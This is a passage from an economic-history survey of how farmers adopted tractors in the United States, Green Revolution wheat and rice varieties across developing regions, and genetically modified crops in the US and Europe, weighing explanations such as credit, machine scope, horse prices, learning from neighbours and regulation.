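| Pacific | 7.5 | 20.8 | 27.6 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| New England | 1.4 | 10.5 | 19.2 | 44.9 | 74.2 | 81.0 |
| West South Central (Texas and neighbours) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 14.9 | 38.4 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
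| East South Central (Kentucky to Mississippi) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 70.7 |
| **Tractors' share of farm horsepower** | | | | | | |
| United States | 10.8 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 96.6 | – |

By 1940, tractor adoption in the East South Central states had only reached the national level of 1920, while in the northern plains it had reached 45 percent.

Nationally, fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor in 1940, but tractors supplied almost two-thirds of farm horsepower. Both shares took about 33 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final level, if the 1969 figure is taken as the ceiling for the share of farms. But tractors supplied half of all farm horsepower by about 1934, while half of all farms had one only around 1951.

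A small part of the gap comes from farms without draft power. In 1940 about 24 percent of farms had no tractor, horse or mule. These farms lower the percentage of farms with tractors but don't affect the horsepower figure. Leaving them out raises the share of farms with tractors only from 23 to 30 percent. Farm size accounts for more of the gap, because large farms bought tractors first and used more power. Among farms that produced $6,000 to $9,999 worth of output in 1940, more than 76 percent had a tractor.

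The horsepower share also rises when farmers add tractors without giving up their horses. Between 1920 and 1940, tractor power grew from 2.5 million to 25.0 million horsepower, while animal power fell only from 21.0 million to 13.6 million. Tractors supplied 65 percent of the total in 1940, even though farmers had kept about two-thirds of their animal power. Four-fifths of the farms with a tractor that year still had horses or mules. Neither measure is a good guide to depth of use, because a tractor that works ten days a year counts as much as one that works a hundred.

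### Credit

Whichever measure is used, farmers took a generation to switch. Sally Clarke argued in 1991 that Corn Belt farmers switched too slowly because they were short of credit, a case set out in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017). She calculated that in 1929 a tractor was profitable on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, yet only about half of those farms had one. The shortfall tended to be greater where farmers had less cash and more mortgage debt. It narrowed in the 1930s, when federal New Deal programmes supported crop prices and lent money to farmers.

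Gross doubts that credit was the main obstacle. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the leading buyers of tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed after the First World War and mortgage foreclosure rates were near 50 percent. Ford and International Harvester, the largest makers, offered financing. Around 1930 roughly 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25 percent had a tractor, and the economic historian William White notes that farmers were paying cash for the cars. A family that had just bought a car may have had nothing left for a tractor, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that most of these farmers were unable to raise the money.

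Clarke's shortfall also depends heavily on the figure of 100 acres. Most studies found that horses and tractors cost nearly the same, and Olmstead and Rhode point out that when costs are this close, a small error in the price of feed or labour moves the threshold a long way. Scholars have not agreed on whether horses or tractors had the higher fixed costs. A tractor cost more to buy than a comparable team, but horses had to be fed even when they weren't working. If horses had the higher fixed costs, small farms should have been the first to buy tractors, but they were not.

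Olmstead and Rhode still give credit some role. Large farmers could probably borrow on better terms, which helps explain why small farms bought later.

### What the early tractors could do

Many of the farmers whom Clarke counted as late would have had to keep most of their horses after buying a tractor. Corn farmers had to cultivate between the rows to control weeds while the plants were growing. The Fordson, the small mass-produced tractor Ford introduced in 1917, sat too low for this and had fixed wheel spacing. A 1922 study that Gross cites found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains, but only 38 percent for row crops such as corn. The rest of the work on the corn took four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A Corn Belt farmer who bought a Fordson could therefore sell at most two horses.

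International Harvester was working on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. Two years later its executives voted to stop funding the project, and only special funding from the company's president kept it going. The tractor, called the Farmall, went on general sale in 1925. It stood high enough to pass over growing plants, and the farmer could adjust its wheels to the width of the rows. From 1925 to 1930 the four leading makers built 759,000 fixed-type tractors and 146,000 general-purpose ones. Over the next ten years they built 167,000 fixed-type tractors and 816,000 general-purpose ones.

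Gross calls a technology's range of uses its "scope" and tested its importance using about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose 4 percentage points more for every additional 10 percentage points of a county's farmland in wheat. The share in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. In 1940, tractor owners in wheat counties were much more likely to have a model from before 1930, and those in corn counties were much more likely to have one from after 1935. These results hold when Gross controls for farm size, mortgage rates and debts, distance from the makers' branch houses, and New Deal spending in the county, which is the most direct evidence against credit as the main cause of the Corn Belt's delay.

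Scope explains the early 1920s less well. Until 1925, tractor ownership in Iowa and Illinois kept pace with ownership in North Dakota and Kansas, even though the Fordson was no better at cultivating corn in those years than it was later. By 1930, 29 percent of Iowa farms had a tractor, though most tractors on American farms could not cultivate corn. Many farmers evidently found one worth having for ploughing and similar work. The wheat states pulled ahead only after 1925, perhaps partly because of the combine, which cut and threshed grain in one pass and drew its power from the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode cite a finding that a tractor's profitability in the wheat belt of the 1920s and 1930s depended on whether the farmer also bought a combine.

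Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn counties as in wheat counties, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, but that the difference would have been small by 1940. The tractor's limited scope therefore held back one large region for about a decade, a small part of the national delay.

It also does not explain the South. By the late 1920s general-purpose tractors could do much of the work in cotton before the harvest, but no machine could yet pick it well. Farmers in Texas and Oklahoma bought tractors anyway, because they could hire migrant workers for the picking. Landlords farther east usually secured their pickers with year-long sharecropping contracts, so they saved little by using a machine in the spring. Gross takes this argument from the economic historian Warren Whatley. The regional figures for 1940 fit it, with tractors on 15 percent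 of farms in the West South Central states and less than 4 percent in the East South Central states.

### Better tractors and higher wages

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers nationally waited to adopt tractors because the early models were poor and farm labour was cheap, so the delay needs no special explanation such as scarce credit. Using data on the prices and features of nearly all models, they estimate that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its price after inflation rose only modestly. Farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

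A wage rise favours tractors because horses take more labour. Somebody has to feed and tend them every day, and a driver gets less done with horses than with a tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that a 1 percent rise in the cost of horse work, relative to tractor work, raises the ratio of tractor work to horse work by about 5.5 percent. Even a moderate difference in cost is therefore enough to move most of the work from one to the other.

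They then removed one cause at a time from their model. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940.

The model closely fits the actual number of tractors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Manuelli and Seshadri fitted so much of the model to the historical record. They chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. They estimated how readily tractors replaced horses from data on the years in between, and adjusted productivity so that total farm output matched the record. They show that slow adoption could have been sensible for farmers throughout, but not that it was. The model also fits the number of horses less well, with a faster decline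 after 1940 than actually occurred on farms.

The timing supports both causes, but in different decades. During the 1920s the tractor's share of horsepower rose from 11 to 40 percent while wages stayed flat, so the cause must have been better or cheaper machines. White's quality-adjusted price series falls steeply until the mid-1920s. The main features of the modern tractor were in place by the 1940s, and wages then doubled as war industries and the armed forces took workers off the land. The share of farms with a tractor rose from 23 to 47 percent in that decade.

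Gross's main objection is that a single national measure of tractor quality hides the difference between wheat and corn. In 1922, a Fordson worked well on a Kansas wheat farm but poorly on an Iowa corn farm. Averaging the two accounts reasonably well for the national total, but it would have misled anyone trying to predict where tractors would spread next.

### Replacing a stock of horses

Olmstead and Rhode begin with the more than 20 million work animals that farmers already owned when the tractor arrived. A horse works for many years, and its owner gives up only its resale value by keeping it. That value fell as tractors spread. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, partly because tractors helped increase the supply of crops. The tractor therefore made horses cheaper to use, and many farmers could reasonably keep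 working the ones they had, even though nobody would have bred replacements.

This also explains why so many studies found little difference in cost between the two. When a durable asset loses its advantage, its price falls until somebody is willing to use it. A comparison at current prices then shows a near tie, even if the older technology has no future.

Breeders' decisions show more clearly what people expected. Raising a colt to working age took about three years, so breeders had to judge what a horse would be worth by then. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of a mature horse's price to the cost of raising one "Dobbin's q". A lasting 10 percent fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, six important states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department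 of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population. The average work animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935.

Measured by the power capacity farmers added each year, the switch from horses and mules to tractors was largely complete before most farms had a tractor. From the mid-1920s on, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 percent of new capacity, except at the bottom of the Depression, and tractors made up the rest. Only 7 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925.

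Measuring new investment has its own bias toward short-lived equipment, which needs replacing more often. Olmstead and Rhode assume that tractors lost about 13 percent of their value a year in 1925, which suggests a life of seven or eight years. If tractors last 8 years, horses last 16, and each supplies half the power on farms, two-thirds of new investment will go into tractors even if nobody is switching. This bias cannot explain the whole result, since by 1923 farmers were not even replacing the horses they lost. Still, a high share of new spending indicates that a technology is spreading but is a poor measure of how widely it is already used.

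Manuelli and Seshadri dispute that cheap horses delayed the tractor. In their model, holding horse prices at the 1910 level hardly changes adoption, because the purchase price is a small part of the cost of horse work. This addresses only part of Olmstead and Rhode's argument, because they also stress the price of feed, the largest expense. A national model is also a poor test of their claim about the South. In the East South Central states, the price of a horse fell by half between 1920 and 1925, when fewer than 2 percent of farms had a tractor. Some of the horses sold in the South came from farmers who had switched to tractors. Caterpillar dealers in California, for example, took horses in trade and shipped them to the southern market.

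Olmstead and Rhode compared the sizes of some of these effects using data from 48 states in eight census years between 1920 and 1959. Growth in cropland per farm accounted for about 8 percent of the rise in the log odds that a farm had a tractor. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, accounted for another 22 percent. Most of the remainder was a rise common to all states, which Olmstead and Rhode link to better tractors and the spread of information. This agrees with Manuelli and Seshadri, who also found quality more important than wages. However, Olmstead and Rhode reached this explanation by elimination, and the same remainder would include the effect of anything else that changed across the whole country, such as easier credit after 1933.

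### Implements, land and hired tractors

A tractor helps with a crop only by pulling or driving other equipment. One advantage of the Fordson was that it could use the ploughs, harrows and grain combines farmers already had. Farmers needed new equipment to make full use of later models. The Farmall was among the first tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that carries the engine's power directly to the implement behind it. After Ford introduced a three-point hitch in 1938 that attached implements more effectively, manufacturers rushed to produce new ones for it, including pumps and spray booms for pesticides.

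Some of the gains came from changes that look minor. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, recalled that without good air filters his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tyres on its new models in 1932, and six years later 95 percent of new American tractors had them. The tyres reduced vibration, raised pulling efficiency by up to half in some uses, and made it practical to drive between distant fields.

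Each change let tractors do another job that horses had done. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling, the power take-off helped with harvesting, and the general-purpose design handled cultivation. Most farms could not do without horses entirely until the early 1940s. The share of farms with a tractor and no work animals rose from 4.5 percent in 1940 to 38 percent in 1954. A farmer who kept both a tractor and horses for fifteen years was paying for two systems and probably gained much less from the tractor during that time.

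Tractors could spread before all of their complements did. In Iowa, about 55 percent of farms had a tractor in 1940, but at most 10 percent had a mechanical corn harvester, according to Gross. Farmers there bought tractors for the jobs tractors could already do.

Many farmers also enlarged their farms. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who said their tractors were profitable had added land, by an average of about 120 acres. This figure covers only satisfied owners, so it probably overstates what was typical there. In North and South Dakota, 44 percent of adopters had added land, by an average of 139 acres. Later surveys found the same tendency.

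A tractor could be profitable even if it cost more per acre than horses, provided it let the farmer work more land. A small team of horses may plough cheaply but leave part of the land unploughed when the season ends. The early twentieth-century economist A. V. Chayanov made this point about Russian peasant families, who had trouble hiring help in the busiest weeks. A machine that gets them through those weeks lets them farm more land and use their own labour more fully the rest of the year. Olmstead and Rhode think the same reasoning fits the American North, where hired workers were scarce.

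These surveys show that farm acreage changed, although the usual threshold calculation treats it as fixed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8 percent, and that doubling those odds raised cropland per farm by about 18 percent. Some farmers who were below the threshold in one year had bought or rented enough land to be above it a few years later.

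Farmers with too little land to justify a tractor could also use one to work for others. Between 1905 and 1909, custom work, meaning work for hire on other people's farms, made up about 44 percent of the ploughing by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some custom work, and owners with small farms were far more likely to offer it. As with the reaper, custom work spread the machine's fixed cost over more acres than the owner farmed.

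Hiring also distorts the count of adopters, because the census records a farmer who pays a neighbour to plough with a tractor as not having one. The share of farms with neither a tractor nor work animals was about a quarter in both 1940 and 1954, well above its level in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of the increase to contractors. Some of the fifth of farms that still had no tractor in 1969 were probably hiring one, so the figure of 81 percent is an upper limit on ownership but probably understates use.

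### Farms that disappeared

When one farmer adds 120 acres in a settled district, someone else usually has to give them up. The share of farms with a tractor can therefore rise without any farmer buying one. If 50 of 100 farms have tractors and 20 of the farms without them close, the share rises from 50 percent to 62.5 percent.

Olmstead and Rhode estimate how large this effect was. According to the Department of Agriculture, by 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of farm work a year, a little under half of it spent caring for animals. Olmstead and Rhode add at least 1.74 billion hours for 1944 to 1959. At 2,000 hours a year, the total equals the work of about 1.72 million people. American farms had an average of 1.8 workers each in 1960, so that labour would have staffed about 956,000 more farms. With the same total farmland, the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297.

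The estimate assumes that the number of workers per farm would have stayed the same without the tractor. That is plausible, since that number stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 from 1910 to 1960 while almost everything else about farming changed. But the estimate is calculated from labour savings, not from a count of farmers who left because of tractors. Some would have left anyway for better wages in the cities, and their leaving gave those who stayed a stronger reason to buy a machine.

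The acreage figures imply about 3.9 million farms in 1960, of which about 2.8 million had a tractor. If the 956,000 farms that closed had survived without buying one, the share of farms with a tractor would have been about 58 percent instead of 72. The closures probably raised the share by less than that, because some of the farms that closed must have had tractors.

The tractor also put pressure on farmers who never bought one. The country used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960. The freed land could grow crops for sale, and Olmstead and Rhode conclude that this almost surely lowered crop and livestock prices. Farmers who kept their horses received the lower prices without the labour savings that helped tractor owners cope with them.

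## High-yield and genetically modified seeds across countries

American regions adopted hybrid corn and the tractor at different times, but they shared one government and much the same seed and machinery companies. Countries differ far more. The best-measured comparison of countries comes from the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests that began in the mid-1960s when public research centres bred new wheat and rice varieties and gave them to any developing country that wanted them. Unlike hybrid corn, wheat and rice can be resown without losing yield, so farmers could save part of their harvest as seed or sell it to a neighbour. Adoption still differed greatly between countries, and patents and company sales plans therefore explain very little of the difference.

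### Short wheat and short rice

A farmer who puts a lot of nitrogen fertilizer on traditional wheat or rice may lose much of the crop, because the tall plants grow top-heavy and fall over. Breeders solved this with semi-dwarf varieties, which have short, stiff stalks. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) explain in *Two Blades of Grass* that a semi-dwarf plant stays upright under heavy fertilizer and puts more of its energy into grain and less into straw. The new plants also matured sooner and depended less on day length than older tropical varieties.

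The high-yield wheat came from a programme in Mexico that the Rockefeller Foundation had funded since the 1940s. Its lead scientist, Norman Borlaug, took semi-dwarf seed to India in 1963, and India released two varieties in 1965. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, made its first successful crosses in 1962 and sent the resulting rice to other countries in the mid-1960s. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1978 it covered about two-thirds of their wheat land.

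Farmers gained most from high-yield seed when they also had fertilizer and water. Suppose a field yields 1.0 tonne with the old seed and no fertilizer. Fertilizer alone raises this to 1.4, new seed alone to 1.2, and the two together to 2.5. Using both adds 1.5 tonnes, much more than the 0.6 tonnes from summing their separate gains. Water matters too, because a farmer who has paid for fertilizer loses the money if the rains fail. Evenson and Gollin (2001) report in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* that most of the farmers who adopted quickly had irrigation.

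The seed had some value even without these complements. In the farm-level studies that Gollin and colleagues cite, modern varieties typically yielded at least 50 percent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. But such an average poorly predicts gains on dry fields, where a variety bred for irrigated land may do no better than the one it replaces.

### Adoption by region

*Crop Variety Improvement and its Effect on Productivity* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) gives the fullest count of modern variety use, covering eleven food crops. It defines modern varieties as those that came from scientific breeding programmes after 1965. Across developing countries, they covered 9 percent of the area planted with these crops in 1970, 29 percent in 1980, 46 percent in 1990 and 63 percent in 1998. Tables from the same research, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), give the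 shares by region and crop.

| Percent of area in modern varieties | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All crops** | | | | |
| Asia | 13 | 43 | 63 | 82 |
| Latin America | 8 | 23 | 39 | 52 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| **Wheat** | | | | |
| Asia | 19 | 49 | 74 | 86 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5 | 22 | 32 | 52 |
| **Rice** | | | | |
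| Asia | 10 | 35 | 55 | 65 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 2 | 15 | 40 |
| **Maize (corn)** | | | | |
| Asia | 10 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 4 | 15 | 17 |
| **Sorghum** | | | | |
| Asia | 4 | 20 | 54 | 70 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 8 | 15 | 26 |
| **Cassava** | | | | |
| Asia | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The Asian total of 82 percent for 1998 looks too high. Only wheat and potatoes exceeded that level, and rice, by far the largest crop, was at 65 percent. Weighting the main crops by the area Asian farmers planted gives a figure closer to 70 percent. Africa still comes last by a wide margin.

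Much of the growth in adoption in Asia came from improvements to the seed after its release. The first semi-dwarf rice varieties had little resistance to local pests and diseases, and breeders spent the next decades adding it. Evenson and Gollin concluded in their study of India that the first generation alone would have spread to only about 35 percent of irrigated and rainfed rice land. Later generations raised the share above 80 percent. A forecast that correctly estimated the ceiling for the 1966 varieties would have been less than half the share that improved rice eventually reached.

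### Why Africa lagged

Evenson and Gollin compare Africa's delay with Alabama's long wait for locally bred hybrid corn. In the 1960s and 1970s, national and international programmes tried to save time in Africa by importing varieties from Asia and Latin America. Governments released a fair number of these, but few farmers planted any except the wheat. Most of the rice bred in the Philippines suited irrigated paddies, but much of Africa's rice grows on unflooded upland fields. The West African rice centre was unstable through the 1970s and became fully effective only after it moved from a city in Liberia to an experiment station in Côte d'Ivoire.

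These releases make the start of the adoption lag hard to date. African farmers look very slow if the lag starts with the first official release, but much like farmers elsewhere if it starts with the first variety that did well on their land. Modern rice went from 15 to 40 percent of the area in Africa between 1990 and 1998, and from 10 to 35 percent in Asia between 1970 and 1980.

Africa also grew crops that breeders had neglected. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international centres started with good breeding lines and a clear idea of what they wanted. For cassava, a starchy root that feeds much of tropical Africa, they had no improved plants. Gollin and colleagues date the first variety released by an international centre to 1965 for wheat and 1966 for rice and maize, but to 1982 for millet, 1983 for sorghum, 1984 for cassava and 1990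 for yams. Africa has about half the world's sorghum and pearl millet land and about two-thirds of the world's cassava land.

Evenson and Gollin's regional crop areas allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of crops contributed to the adoption gap between Asia and Africa. In 1980, modern varieties covered about 36 percent of the area planted with wheat, rice, maize, sorghum, millet, cassava and potatoes in Asia, and 4 percent in Africa. If Asia had grown Africa's mix of these crops while keeping its own adoption rate for each, its figure would have been about 23 percent. The mix therefore accounts for about 13 of the 32 percentage points between them. By 1998 the gap had grown to about 50 points, and the mix accounted for only about 7. The calculation uses the same crop areas for both years, but the result is clear enough that better data probably wouldn't reverse it.

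The late breeding of improved cassava and sorghum was therefore an important cause of Africa's delay at first, but a minor one by the end of the century. Most of the later gap arose because African farmers adopted improved varieties less than Asian farmers growing the same crop. Two likely reasons are that the varieties did not suit African conditions and that fertilizer and irrigation were scarce. Cassava supports the first explanation, because the international centres aimed much of their cassava breeding at Africa, and by 1998 African farmers had adopted more of the improved cassava than Asian farmers had.

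Evenson and Gollin give less weight to weak African institutions, pointing out that African governments spent as much on farm research and advice, relative to the value of farm output, as Asian governments did. But spending ratios do not measure how well a programme works, and the history of the West African rice centre suggests that organisation mattered too. The international centres' own umbrella organisation commissioned the study, which is a reason for some caution about how much credit it gives to breeding.

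The gap has narrowed since. Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that adoption in sub-Saharan Africa rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades. Even so, Walker and Alwang (2015) judged in *Crop Improvement, Adoption and Impact of Improved Varieties in Food Crops* that an African farmer was still more likely to plant a local variety much like the one his great-grandparents grew. Some farmers whom an adoption survey would count as users of a modern variety, such as groundnut growers in West Africa, were planting improved varieties more than 40 years old.

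### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Countries that adopted the new seed early also tended to grow richer, but this doesn't prove that the seed made them richer, because good roads and a capable government might have contributed to both. Gollin and colleagues therefore use the dates when the international centres first released a modern variety of each crop, rather than comparing adopters with non-adopters. No single developing country controlled those dates.

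They begin with crop yields in 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010. Within each country and year, they compare crops that already had a modern variety with crops that did not, including nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that never received one. This removes the effect of anything that affects all of a country's crops alike, such as a drought or a new road. Yields in the two groups followed the same trend before the modern varieties were released. Ten years after a release, the crop's yield was 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and after forty years it was 75 percent higher. Cereals gained about 1.3 percent a year, roots and tubers 0.9, and pulses such as beans and lentils 0.7.

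Next they work out how much each country stood to gain from what it was growing in 1961–1964, before the seed arrived:

G = Σ sₖ e^(αₖ Tₖ)

Here sₖ is crop k's share of the country's food output before the Green Revolution, αₖ is the yearly gain for that crop, and Tₖ is the number of years since its first release. Using the averages for each crop type, a country that grew only wheat would have had 45 years of gains at 1.3 percent by 2010, which makes G about 1.8, an 80 percent increase. A country that grew only cassava would have had 26 years of gains at 0.9 percent, an increase of about 26 percent. The average increase across actual countries was 44 percent.

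The last step compares income growth in countries with high and low values of G, adjusting for the share of people who worked in farming. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17 percent, or 1,273 dollars, lower in 2010. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been 392 dollars per person. The total loss by 2010 would have been about 83 trillion dollars, roughly a year of world output. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields lowered birth rates more than death rates.

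These effects are surprisingly large for a change in seeds, partly because higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. Slower population growth, which left fewer children for each working adult, accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

The yield estimates are the strongest part of the study. Their one flaw is that they use the international centres' release dates, although national breeders sometimes released modern varieties earlier. By 1980, before the study's release date for either crop, modern varieties already covered 20 percent of Asia's sorghum and 30 percent of its millet. The study therefore probably understates the gains for those two crops.

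The income estimates are less certain. Countries that grew a lot of rice, wheat and maize began to pull ahead around 1975, ten years after the first releases. Gradual adoption would explain that delay, but so would anything else that helped those countries from the mid-1970s on, such as China's market reforms. Gollin and colleagues show that incomes were not diverging significantly before 1965, which rules out older differences between countries as the cause but not differences that arose later. The 17 percent figure is best read as evidence that a decade's delay was very costly, not as a precise measure of the cost.

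Farmers who waited longest to adopt modern varieties may also have lost from lower food prices. Evenson and Gollin estimate that without modern varieties in developing countries, world food prices in 2000 would have been 29 to 61 percent higher. Lower prices helped everyone who bought food but hurt farmers still selling the old varieties, much as the tractor had hurt American farmers who kept their horses.

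### Learning from neighbours

Even where the seed suited the land, farmers had to learn how to grow it. Semi-dwarf wheat needed different amounts of fertilizer and water than the wheat they knew. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) followed a national sample of rural Indian households during the early years of the new seed to find out how much this learning mattered.

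In their model, the farmer knows that the new seed is good but does not know the best amount of fertilizer or other inputs to use. His profit falls with the square of his error. Each planting, by him or by a neighbour, gives him a rough indication of the right amount, so his expected loss from not knowing it is

L = 1 / (p + aS + bN)

where p measures what he knew at the start, S is the number of times he has planted the seed and N the number of times his neighbours have. The constants a and b measure how much he learns from each of his own and each of their plantings. If p and a are both 1 and he learns only from his own fields, the loss falls from 1 to a half after one planting and to a quarter after three. Early trials teach him the most.

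The Indian data fitted this account. Farmers' lack of knowledge about managing the seed was a significant barrier to adoption, and it shrank with experience. A farmer earned more from the seed if he had grown it before, and also if his neighbours had. Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers did not fully consider how their own trials benefited the rest of the village. Each therefore had some reason to wait and learn from others' mistakes, which slows adoption.

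Farmers can learn from a neighbour's results only if his fields resemble their own. *Social Learning in a Heterogeneous Population* (Kaivan Munshi, 2004) compares Indian wheat and rice growers in the same period. Wheat growers relied heavily on their neighbours' experience when deciding how much of the new seed to plant. Rice growers relied on it much less and experimented more on their own land. Munshi attributes this to more varied growing conditions in the rice areas and to early rice varieties that were more sensitive to those conditions. A rice grower who saw a neighbour's crop fail could not tell whether the seed or the soil was the cause.

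A small change to Foster and Rosenzweig's model shows how much differences between farms can limit what farmers learn from their neighbours. Suppose the best amount of fertilizer on a farm equals the village average plus a difference specific to that farm, which nobody can observe directly. By watching enough neighbours, a farmer can learn the village average exactly, but he learns nothing about his own farm's difference from it. If that difference accounts for a tenth of his initial uncertainty, watching neighbours can remove nine-tenths of his loss from using the wrong amount. If it accounts for six-tenths, watching them can remove only four-tenths, and he has to find out the rest for himself.

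Research on African smallholders summarised by UC Davis also found that social networks influenced adoption less in villages where conditions varied more. Contact with users, which drives adoption in the epidemic model of diffusion, may therefore persuade few people where conditions differ.

### Genetically modified crops in the United States

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The two dominant traits were herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills most other plants, so a farmer can spray the whole field after the crop has come up. Insect-resistant corn carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. The US Department of Agriculture has published the share of acreage planted with these crops for every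 year since 1996.

| Year | Herbicide-tolerant soybeans (%) | Insect-resistant corn (%) | Year | Herbicide-tolerant soybeans (%) | Insect-resistant corn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7 | 1 | 2006 | 89 | 40 |
| 1997 | 17 | 8 | 2007 | 91 | 49 |
| 1998 | 44 | 19 | 2008 | 92 | 57 |
| 1999 | 56 | 26 | 2009 | 91 | 63 |
| 2000 | 54 | 19 | 2010 | 93 | 63 |
| 2001 | 68 | 19 | 2011 | 94 | 65 |
| 2002 | 75 | 24 | 2012 | 93 | 67 |
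| 2003 | 81 | 29 | 2013 | 93 | 76 |
| 2004 | 85 | 33 | 2014 | 94 | 80 |
| 2005 | 87 | 35 | 2015 | 94 | 81 |

The department changed surveys between 1999 and 2000, so the small dip in soybean adoption that year may not be real. Nationally, adoption of the soybeans took about eight years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, which was about 94 percent. Hybrid corn took about that long in many single states and much longer nationally.

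Adoption was fast partly because farmers already had most of what they needed to use the new trait. It came in seed, which most of them already bought every year from the same dealers, and they planted it with the same machines. Soybean growers already owned sprayers, and glyphosate had been on sale since the 1970s.

Seed companies could also skip most of the local breeding that had delayed hybrid corn in the South. To add a gene to a variety that already does well in, say, southern Minnesota, a breeder crosses it with a plant that carries the gene, then repeatedly crosses the offspring that inherited the gene with the Minnesota variety. The donor plant's other genes make up half of the total after the first cross, and their share averages under 2 percent after five more. The result is nearly the old variety plus one gene, and companies could do this for hundreds of varieties at once.

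Insect-resistant corn also came in the seed, but its 10-90 time was about sixteen years, twice as long as for soybeans, so convenient delivery cannot be the whole explanation. If anything, corn should have been faster, since corn growers had bought fresh seed every year for half a century, while some soybean growers still saved their own and had to stop to use the new trait.

The difference lies in the problems the traits addressed. Every soybean field has weeds every year, but the first insect-resistant corn controlled mainly the European corn borer, which does serious damage only in some places and years. Many farmers therefore had no reason to pay extra for it. Adoption rose again after 2003, when companies added resistance to rootworm, another major corn pest, and began selling seed that combined several traits. As with the general-purpose tractor, more farms needed the technology once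 it could do more.

Profit, as economists usually measure it, does not explain the spread of herbicide-tolerant soybeans well. In *Adoption of Bioengineered Crops*, Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo and William McBride (2002) found that these soybeans had no significant effect on farms' net returns in the late 1990s. They suggested that farmers valued simpler weed control and the time it saved, neither of which appears in a farm's accounts. Their explanation is plausible, since many American farmers had jobs off the farm, but it widens the meaning of profit, as Griliches did in his reply to the sociologists.

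### Refusal in Europe

European farmers could have bought similar seed, but almost none planted it. In 1998 the European Union approved MON810, an insect-resistant corn that is still the only genetically modified crop grown commercially there. At its peak in 2013, it covered about 150,000 hectares, less than 2 percent of the EU's corn. New approvals stopped for several years after 1998 while governments argued over safety and labelling. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and 17 of the 28 members at the time did so for their whole territory.

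Most of that was in Spain, where the government allowed the seed and the corn borer is a serious pest in some regions. Spanish farmers planted it on close to a third of their corn land. European farmers who had a pest problem and legal permission behaved much like American ones, so it is unlikely that the seed was unsuited to Europe or that European farmers were unusually cautious.

Consumer opposition, as well as the law, held back modified crops in Europe. Supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s. The EU requires a label on food that contains these ingredients, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed, and European livestock farmers import many millions of tonnes of modified soy each year. Europe therefore uses a lot of modified crops but grows almost none, which a count of planted acres doesn't show.

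Withholding legal approval does not always stop farmers from planting a crop. Brazilian farmers planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans smuggled from Argentina for years before their government legalised the crop, and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat grew insect-resistant cotton before India authorised any in 2002. In both places farmers gained a lot and buyers did not object. European farmers faced stricter enforcement and had fewer willing buyers.

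The EU is changing its rules for gene-edited plants, in which breeders alter the plant's own DNA, usually without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the law on genetically modified organisms covers such plants. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on lighter rules for plants with a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. The new rules are to apply two years after they enter into force, so the older law still governs these plants throughout 2026. The agreement excludes herbicide tolerance and built-in insecticides, the traits that spread so quickly in the United States, so plants edited to have them will remain under the strict rules.

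### Telling the causes of a lag apart

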